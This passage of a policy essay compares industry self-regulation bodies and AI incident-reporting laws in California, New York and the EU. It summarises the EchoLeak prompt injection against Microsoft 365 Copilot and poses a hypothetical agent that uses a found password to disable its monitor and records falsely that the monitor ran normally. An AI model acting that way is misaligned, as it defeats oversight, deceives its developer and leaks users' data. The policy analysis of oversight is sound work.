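Companies have sometimes set up review bodies themselves, usually after a disaster and often in the hope of avoiding a stricter law. These bodies cannot subpoena evidence and get most of it from firms that might prefer to keep quiet. How much they learn therefore depends largely on whether openness harms a firm more than secrecy does.

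### When it pays to disclose

Suppose a company has had an incident that no outsider knows about. If it discloses the incident, it will lose some customers, pay for repairs and perhaps face lawsuits. Call this private loss L. Openness may also raise public trust in the whole industry, and the company's own share of that gain is g. If the company conceals the incident, there is a chance, q, that an employee, a journalist or an inspector will expose it. It would then pay the penalty for concealment, P, which includes the losses it was trying to avoid. A company that considers only its own finances will disclose when

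L < g + qP

For a hypothetical firm, L is 10, g is 4 and P is 20. If the chance of exposure, q, is 0.2, then g + qP is 8, which is less than L, so the firm conceals. If q is 0.4, g + qP is 12, and the firm discloses. The decision changes at q = 0.3. One employee who is willing to talk can raise q above that level without any new law, though a company can lower it again by frightening its employees.

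Rivals affect the decision because they share the gain in trust. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to free-ride, leaving the effort to others. Suppose there are four equal firms, and one firm's openness is worth 16 to the industry, or 4 to each firm. If the other three hide their own incidents, the public hears bad news from only one company, and the gain in trust might shrink to 4, or 1 for each firm. Now even a 0.4 chance of exposure is too low to make disclosure worthwhile, since 1 + 8 = 9. The other three firms face the same calculation, so all four may conceal their incidents even though they would all be better off if everyone were open.

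A legal duty that applies equally to every firm can lower L. Suppose 6 of the firm's loss of 10 is business it would lose to competitors that have reported no incidents. If they all have to report their incidents too, customers have less reason to leave, and L could fall to 4. The firm would then disclose even with a g of 1 and a 0.2 chance of exposure.

| Situation | L | g | qP | g + qP | Result |
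|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure unlikely (q = 0.2) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Conceals |
| Exposure more likely (q = 0.4) | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Discloses |
| Rivals free-ride (q = 0.4) | 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 | Conceals |
| Equal legal duty (q = 0.2) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Discloses |

The duty has this effect only if firms expect their rivals to obey it. Real managers also have to guess at q and P, and some disclose incidents because they think they should.

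### The nuclear industry's private grades

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led utilities to cancel nearly 100 planned or unfinished reactors, most of them unconnected to the company responsible. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The main study of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is titled *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes the utilities' position after the accident. According to StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy that reviewed nuclear safety for a federal commission, Rees found that the founders also wanted to escape stricter government regulation.

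The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 blowout, examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. An INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied a plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching people work and operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO inspected each site once every two years.

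Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. StoneTurn sums up Rees's account of these meetings as "management by embarrassment". A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

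At first, embarrassment was not enough to make every member comply. James Ellis, a retired admiral who then ran INPO, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that some members had ignored its findings during its first five years. After a group of senior utility executives led by Lee Sillin reviewed INPO in 1985, the institute adopted the numerical grades and wrote harsher reports. The industry's shared insurance company added financial pressure by insuring only INPO members and using the grades to set premiums.

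INPO had the power of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), behind it. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox 2000). Rees describes how INPO got managers replaced at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the NRC had already closed that plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

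Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, and state officials set prices that let them recover their approved costs. Households couldn't switch to a safer nuclear company, so a utility that told the others about a faulty valve lost no business to them. It also had good reason to want them to fix their own valves, because an accident at any plant could close the rest. In the calculation, L was low and g was high, and inspectors from other utilities raised q. INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s. By then insurers and the NRC relied on it, and electricity from a badly graded plant was still the same as any other.

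Ellis told the commission that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the power it could have produced at full capacity and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 it produced more than 91 per cent and typically had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' radiation exposure was about a sixth of the earlier level. These figures come from INPO's own chief, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no outsiders to compare them with. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also changed its rules after 1979 and owners earned more from plants that ran without interruption, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO also did not prevent the near-disaster at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC had given that plant its top rating shortly before.

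### Should INPO publish its grades?

At first, INPO sent its reports to every member. After the Sillin review it gave each report only to the utility concerned, and Ellis said that people then talked more openly about their problems. According to StoneTurn, the industry rejected only one of the recommendations made by Sillin's group, which was to name both the best plants and those needing special attention. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also called for publicly identifying plants that performed badly year after year.

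An organisation founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader spent nine years trying to get INPO reports from the NRC under freedom of information law. An appeals court decided in 1992 that the NRC could keep the reports secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. StoneTurn incorrectly says INPO won in the Supreme Court in 1993. Rees got INPO documents only because one member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a federal agency and had to release them.

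StoneTurn argues that INPO will never have its full influence until utilities publish its findings. Ellis's point about candour has some weight, since pilots also report more when they are safe from punishment. But the pilots' reporting scheme publishes its reports without names, while people living near a nuclear plant can't find out its INPO grade. They have to trust the NRC, which sees INPO's assessments, to act on a bad one.

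That makes the NRC's independence important to INPO. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) records a February 2026 discussion in which experts said that events of the past year had challenged that independence, and suggested that INPO could speak up for a strong regulator. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO now monitors plants' data between inspections, so that a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry.

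### Oil and coal ash

In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill urged oil companies to create a safety institute like INPO. The institute would audit each company and compare safety records at annual meetings, and companies might have to report their scores to their insurers. The commission wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and lobby.

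The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* favored the idea but noted three difficulties. Drilling methods vary more than reactors do, companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, is a bigger obstacle for oil companies than for regulated utilities. The companies founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which the commission had warned against doing.

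Electric utilities also failed at self-policing without a regulator to back it up, so competition was not the only obstacle. According to the oil spill commission, political opposition blocked government rules on the toxic ash left over from burning coal, and utilities that had opposed the rules followed a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a member of INPO, so its reactors underwent demanding inspections while its ash ponds had nothing comparable. Coal ash also frightened the public much less than radiation did, so the lack of a regulator may not fully explain the difference.

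### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

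Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but by 2000 had never done so for breaking the codes.

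King and Lenox expected two problems. Firms with poor records might join to improve their image, and members might make less effort after joining. To test this, they used the toxic chemical releases that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

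Firms that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members' scores then improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members', a modest gap given that firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. The gap in scores was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore have stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed it down.

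Firms choose whether to join, so members may have improved slowly because firms with difficult plants were the ones that wanted help. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this problem by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. In their example, if local politicians in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant there, Dow becomes more likely to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. This comparison let them separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

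Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. The method assumes that firms do not apply what they learn at a plant in one state to their plants in another. The size of the effect also depends on the sample and the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some tests. No version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

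The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at cutting pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion injures a firm's own workers, stops production and is almost impossible to hide, so companies already wanted to prevent explosions and the programme could show them how. Cutting routine emissions cost money, and few outsiders would notice whether a firm had done it.

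### Outside certification

King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the industry at first resisted these findings, then acted on them. The industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline firms that broke the rules. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor. King thought the early signs were good.

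Later studies were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010, reports no significant effect on accidents either. One explanation is that auditors certify a plant's management system, and a plant can have excellent procedures for setting targets but still set easy ones.

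The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in members' most serious process accidents. It gives no figures for similar firms outside the programme, so the fall may have had other causes. Responsible Care has lasted more than 35 years, longer than many government agencies, but for much of that time researchers could find no benefit to the people breathing the emissions.

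### Facebook's research panel

Technology companies have mostly set up review panels that cover only their own work. In June 2014 a Facebook data scientist and two academics published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in 2012 they had hidden some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another, to see whether emotions spread online. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote very slightly gloomier ones. Nobody had asked the users for permission beyond the site's general terms. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, decided that its IRB did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The federal rules that require IRBs did not cover Facebook's own research.

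After a public outcry, Facebook announced an internal review process in October 2014. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described it in a 2016 law review article. Managers approved routine studies and sent sensitive ones to a committee of five employees, who could consult other experts. The committee resembled the earliest hospital committees, whose members could all be the researcher's colleagues. Unlike the hospitals, Facebook had no government grant to lose if it ignored its committee.

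Facebook had attracted criticism because it published the experiment. Other websites routinely tested changes on their users without telling anyone, as the dating site OkCupid admitted that July. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer warned in *Nature* the same month that the reaction could lead companies to do such research in secret. The internal panel did not address this problem, because it reviewed only Facebook's studies and Facebook could avoid the next scandal by publishing less.

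### Google's ethics council

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. The year before, thousands of its employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company had responded with a set of AI principles. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss how to apply them.

One member of Google's council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

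This council closed because of objections from Google's own staff, not because of competition. Google faced almost no consequences for closing it, since no customer, insurer or regulator required it and no other company belonged to it. By contrast, a nuclear operator that left INPO would have had to find another insurer for its reactors.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, designed its next panel, the Oversight Board, to be harder to close. The board decides whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that funds the board. The company chose the four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other first members. Trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome decision. The board began taking cases in October 2020.

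Meta must obey the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's advice on general policy. The board's decisions are therefore binding where they affect Meta's business least. Restoring one post has no effect on revenue, whereas a change to how Facebook ranks posts might send users to TikTok, and the board cannot order such a change.

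The board also depends on Meta for evidence. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. The questions covered cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Facebook told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. That September *The Wall Street Journal*, using documents from the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board then said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

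| Question | INPO | Facebook research panel | Google council | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it, and who can abolish it? | The utilities | Facebook | Google | Meta created it; a trust protects it |
| Who pays? | Members' dues | Facebook | Google | The trust, with Meta's money |
| Who appoints its members or head? | A board of utility executives | Facebook | Google | Trustees; Meta helped choose the first members |
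| Can it compel evidence? | Not by law, but insurance depends on membership | No | No | No |
| Can it publish without the firm's consent? | It keeps grades private | No | It planned to publish a report | Yes |

The trust has kept the board going, although Meta had to add $150 million in 2022. The board was still deciding cases in 2025, but in January of that year Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech without consulting it. The board could only complain afterwards that Meta had acted hastily.

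No competitor had joined the board by then. Joining would have exposed YouTube and TikTok to embarrassing public rulings for little gain, since Facebook's reputation was worse than theirs. The European Union's Digital Services Act later achieved part of what the invitation to rivals had not, by requiring platforms to deal with certified bodies that settle disputes over posts. In 2024 the board's trust paid to start one, the Appeals Centre Europe, which began with cases from Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, but all three have the same duty to deal with certified bodies.

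### When rivals accept review

Companies are most willing to let rivals or outsiders inspect them when the public blames all of them for one firm's failure. The researcher Jennifer Nash observed that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Fear of shared blame led the utilities and the chemical companies to start their own programmes. But it was not enough to make members carry them out, because a chemical company could benefit from the industry's better reputation whether or not it had cut its own emissions.

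The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) overcame this with a combination of conditions that the other bodies lacked. It had few members, who could see each other's grades and did not compete for customers. A member that left would have lost its insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that INPO failed to improve. One success is not enough to establish which of these conditions mattered most, though the coal ash spill suggests that a lack of competition was not enough by itself.

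Competition undermines industry-run review most when a review would delay a product or when customers choose a company because they think it is safer. Firms with good reputations then have little reason to share them with careless rivals, and those with bad records have a strong reason to keep them private. Voluntary schemes are also weak where caution immediately reduces profits. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market.

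King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be a regulator, an independent certifier or the press. Later experience with Responsible Care suggests that certifiers who check only paperwork are the weakest of the three. Journalists can raise the chance of exposure, but they depend on company insiders to tell them where to look.

### The objection from newcomers

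Established companies can also use an industry body against new ones. In 1980 a maker of plastic pipes for electrical wiring asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product. The association is private, but many American states adopt its code as law. Steel producers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Critics could object that the largest AI developers would be able to use the standards body discussed in 2026 in the same way, because they would know most about the subject and have the most staff to send to meetings.

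Industry-run review can exclude competitors even if nobody intends it to. A large company can easily spare six weeks of its engineers' time for an inspection, but a firm with 20 employees might have to stop work. Inspectors on loan from a competitor may also learn how a new product works. These risks grow if a firm needs the review body's approval to sell anything, but that dependence also helped the stronger review bodies last.

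Defenders of industry bodies can reply that an accident at a small firm would do just as much harm, and that exempting newcomers would encourage careless companies to stay small. A body can reduce the unfairness by charging fees in proportion to size, as the American audit board does, keeping competitors out of decisions about individual firms, and letting rejected firms appeal to a regulator. Antitrust law also offers some protection. The plastic pipe maker sued one of the steel producers and won in the Supreme Court, but not until 1988, eight years after the vote.

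## AI incident databases and reporting duties, 2020 to 2026

Regulators, certifiers and journalists can put pressure on a company only over incidents they know about. For AI, they have two main sources. Since 2020, volunteers and researchers have compiled public databases, mostly from news stories. More recently, governments have passed laws requiring some developers to report serious incidents to officials. The databases rarely contain enough evidence to explain a failure, and the official reports, which might, will not be public.

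### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a report, and volunteer editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) counted 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, drawn from journalism, academic papers and official inquiries. Editors match reports to incidents by hand, so Russo and colleagues built a program that compares texts and suggests the most likely matches.

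One entry concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. One news report counted 54 workers who needed treatment, and another led with the 24 who went to hospital. Reporters can establish such facts by calling the hospital, but they can seldom get the machine's records.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. A machine-learning model scans news stories for AI incidents and estimates how serious they were. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the monitor is voluntary and relies mostly on the press.

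The databases also count different things, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and puts events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate category, "hazard". A third collection, AIAAIC, includes potential harm, but only if the event has become public. There is no agreed way to count a fault that affects thousands of users, which could be one incident or thousands. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how often AI fails, and they may rise only because journalists are writing more about AI.

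### What the news leaves out

Near misses seldom reach the news. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording them in AI, although older high-risk industries do so routinely.

Outsiders also know little about how developers handle incidents internally. Sidhu and colleagues found that only about half of eleven AI developers' published safety frameworks described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Companies may do more than they publish, but their monitoring also has gaps. In a 2025 study of cloud services for generative AI, which the survey cites, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Users can report only the failures they notice, and they cannot see what an AI system does on a company's private network.

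Even when an incident reaches the news, the story may not be detailed enough to explain it. For example, two self-driving cars of the same model might injure people in similar crashes, one because it braked unexpectedly and the other because it misread a stop sign. A database that records only the vehicle, the injury and a broad technical cause would make the two crashes look alike, even though the cars need different repairs.

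### The evidence an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what investigators would need. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email. It can fail because of how its developer built it, because of something in its surroundings, such as a malicious web page, or because it overlooked or misinterpreted information during the task, and often all three contribute.

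To find out which, investigators need timestamped logs of the instructions the agent received, the outside text it read, its written reasoning and the actions it took. They also need to know the exact version of the model and what the developer had recently changed. Finally, they need information about the agent's tools, including what each tool allowed the agent to do and what errors it returned. In serious cases investigators may have to run the same version again under the same conditions, which requires access to the developer's private systems. The written reasoning is useful but can mislead, because it does not always match the process that produced the agent's actions.

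Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without its user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices describe the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have processed the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as coming from someone else and followed it anyway. Without the logs and the details of the repair, outsiders cannot tell which happened or how much risk remains.

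Such logs may not exist for long. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Logs cost money to keep and contain private information, which are good reasons to store them only briefly. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed period, extending it when someone opens an investigation, and storing them longer where agents do riskier work, such as handling people's money.

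### Four sets of reporting duties

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, grew out of an earlier bill and an expert report rather than a particular accident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier, stricter bill in 2024 and commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues. The report recommended requiring developers to report a narrow set of harms at first and letting users report voluntarily. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026 and uses many of the same definitions. The law firm Wiley compares the two laws in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

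The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run power supplies or choose job applicants. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

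| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of the systems | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Same | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
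| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | European Commission's AI Office | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority for imminent danger |
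| What is published | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislature, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislative leaders, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National penalties, up to the same level for most providers' duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
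| In force | Duty from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The state laws set a high threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Neither the warehouse accident nor a wrongful arrest caused by faulty face recognition would count, although the public databases contain both kinds of case. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, which cover everyday harms of this sort.

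Both states fine only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million for failing to report. A smaller company that trains a large enough model has the same duty but faces no such fine. A powerful model can also fall below the training threshold. Ansari describes a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might need only a hundredth of that if the model does more computing each time someone uses it.

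### Following one incident

Suppose in February 2027 a large Californian developer uses an agent to maintain its own computers. The agent runs on the company's newest model, which exceeds both states' threshold and is also sold in New York and Europe. A monitoring program keeps blocking one of the agent's tasks. The agent finds a password, turns off the monitor, finishes the task and records that the monitor ran normally. An engineer discovers the false record six weeks later. Nobody has been hurt, and no data has left the company.

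If an AI agent deceives its developer and disables a control outside a test, and no journalist hears about it, the incident does not appear in any public database. In California, the company must decide whether it has to report the incident. The agent's behaviour meets most of the definition of a reportable incident, but the company's lawyers also have to decide whether it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They could argue that the agent was only trying to finish a routine job. If they conclude that the incident does not qualify, nobody outside the company has to check their decision. The company must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it could leave this incident out. An employee who disagreed could go to the attorney general, and the law protects some who do.

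If the company does report, it must do so within 15 days of discovering the incident. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The company does not have to attach logs, and if it deletes them after 30 days, the record of that night is already gone. California's Office of Emergency Services must then review the report, and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers the state's government, notes that the public cannot obtain the report and that even legislators may receive a redacted copy. The incident might appear, without the company's name, in the summary for 2028.

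New York would hear about the incident sooner. Its 72-hour deadline starts when the company has enough information to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, so the company gains less by delaying a decision. But the form requires the same four items, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) shows that the reports are exempt from public records requests there too. The European duty probably would not apply, because nobody suffered any of the harms it lists. The voluntary code for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the company could argue that an agent misusing a password on the company's own network was not such a breach.

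If the agent had cut the power to a hospital and a patient had died, both states would probably treat this as a loss of control that caused a death, and the European code would allow the company ten days at most to report it. Newspapers would probably also report the death, so the public would know what had happened, but the company would still own the logs that could explain it.

### What the recipients can do with a report

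None of the four sets of rules requires the body that receives reports to establish the cause of an incident and publish its findings. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to "review" developers' reports but gives it no power to demand logs, enter premises or question staff. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking the law and has general powers to demand documents, but a lawsuit only has to prove a violation, so it may not explain why the failure happened. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

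California may stop receiving some of the reports, because it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require companies to send the state anything. New York has a similar option but requires companies to send it copies.

New York's office has more room to grow because it can write regulations, including rules on what companies must disclose or publish after an incident. It could one day require logs. Developers will pay for the office through fees, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, much as listed companies pay for the US audit board. But the office is part of a state department, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes it answer to the superintendent of financial services. Its budget and staff will therefore depend partly on officials with many other duties.

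The European authorities have the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand documents and automatically generated logs from providers of high-risk systems. Providers must investigate their own serious incidents, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which may include ordering the product off the market. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request information and test a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the provider. The Commission does not have to use these powers after an incident. It has also issued reporting templates, which Sidhu and colleagues criticise for leaving terms vague. For example, an incident's "end date" could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

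### Reporting without blame

These laws keep reports from the public but let them reach authorities who can punish the company. California's emergency office can pass a report to other agencies, and New York's must consider sending it to the attorney general. Either state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a company that admits its engineers skipped a promised check gives the state evidence against itself. Neither state's reporting provision stops a court from using the report, and damages could far exceed a $1 million fine. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to write as little as the law allows.

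Aviation avoids much of this problem by separating NASA's near-miss reports from punishment and the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues think reporting systems work better when they offer some such protection, or when companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk. They cite evidence that many people fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it, so a legal duty alone may not produce many reports.

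Keeping investigators separate from regulators also avoids a conflict of interest. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports, judges companies' safety measures and helps enforce the rules. If it accepted a safety plan that later failed, an honest investigation would have to criticise the office itself. The Federal Aviation Administration faced this conflict in 1970, when its leaders asked to revise crash reports that partly blamed the agency.

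The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot who reports a mistake is usually admitting to a slip, whereas an AI developer might have cut its testing short to release a product before a rival. Protecting the company from punishment could reward that choice. Like the pilots' scheme, an AI scheme could protect reports of near misses but leave cases of harm to the courts. It could also protect the engineer who makes the report without protecting the employer.

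Supporters of wider reporting disagree about how much to collect. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want developers to report every incident and near miss, because small failures can reveal a pattern. Bommasani and colleagues prefer to start narrowly, since too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. Someone must also read every report, and the US government's compulsory scheme for cyberattack reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. SB 53 starts narrowly, but it requires companies to report a near miss only if a model deceives its developer.

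### The objection to secrecy

Confidential reporting may help engineers learn, but it can also remove the public pressure that creates review bodies. The Tuskegee study continued for decades while its results appeared in medical journals, and ended only after a newspaper story. A report in a state office's files is even less public than a journal article. Officials who learn of a serious problem may want more staff or stronger powers but be unable to show voters why.

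California's legislature justified the secrecy on the grounds that a report might contain information that would endanger the public or interfere with the response. That reason is convincing while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but much less so a year after the company has fixed it. The NTSB handles a similar conflict by making its file of factual evidence public later in an investigation. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators release part of the AI incident data or report regularly on trends.

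Removing names from incident reports may not work as well for AI as it does for pilots. There are thousands of pilots, so readers cannot guess which one made a mistake. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a report detailed enough to teach other companies something could easily identify the company involved. Officials may have to leave out the useful details to protect anonymity.

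California will be the first of the two states to face this choice, because its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must start producing yearly summaries in 2027. The office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a confidential portal but does not give the number of reports received.

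## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and its outside investigation

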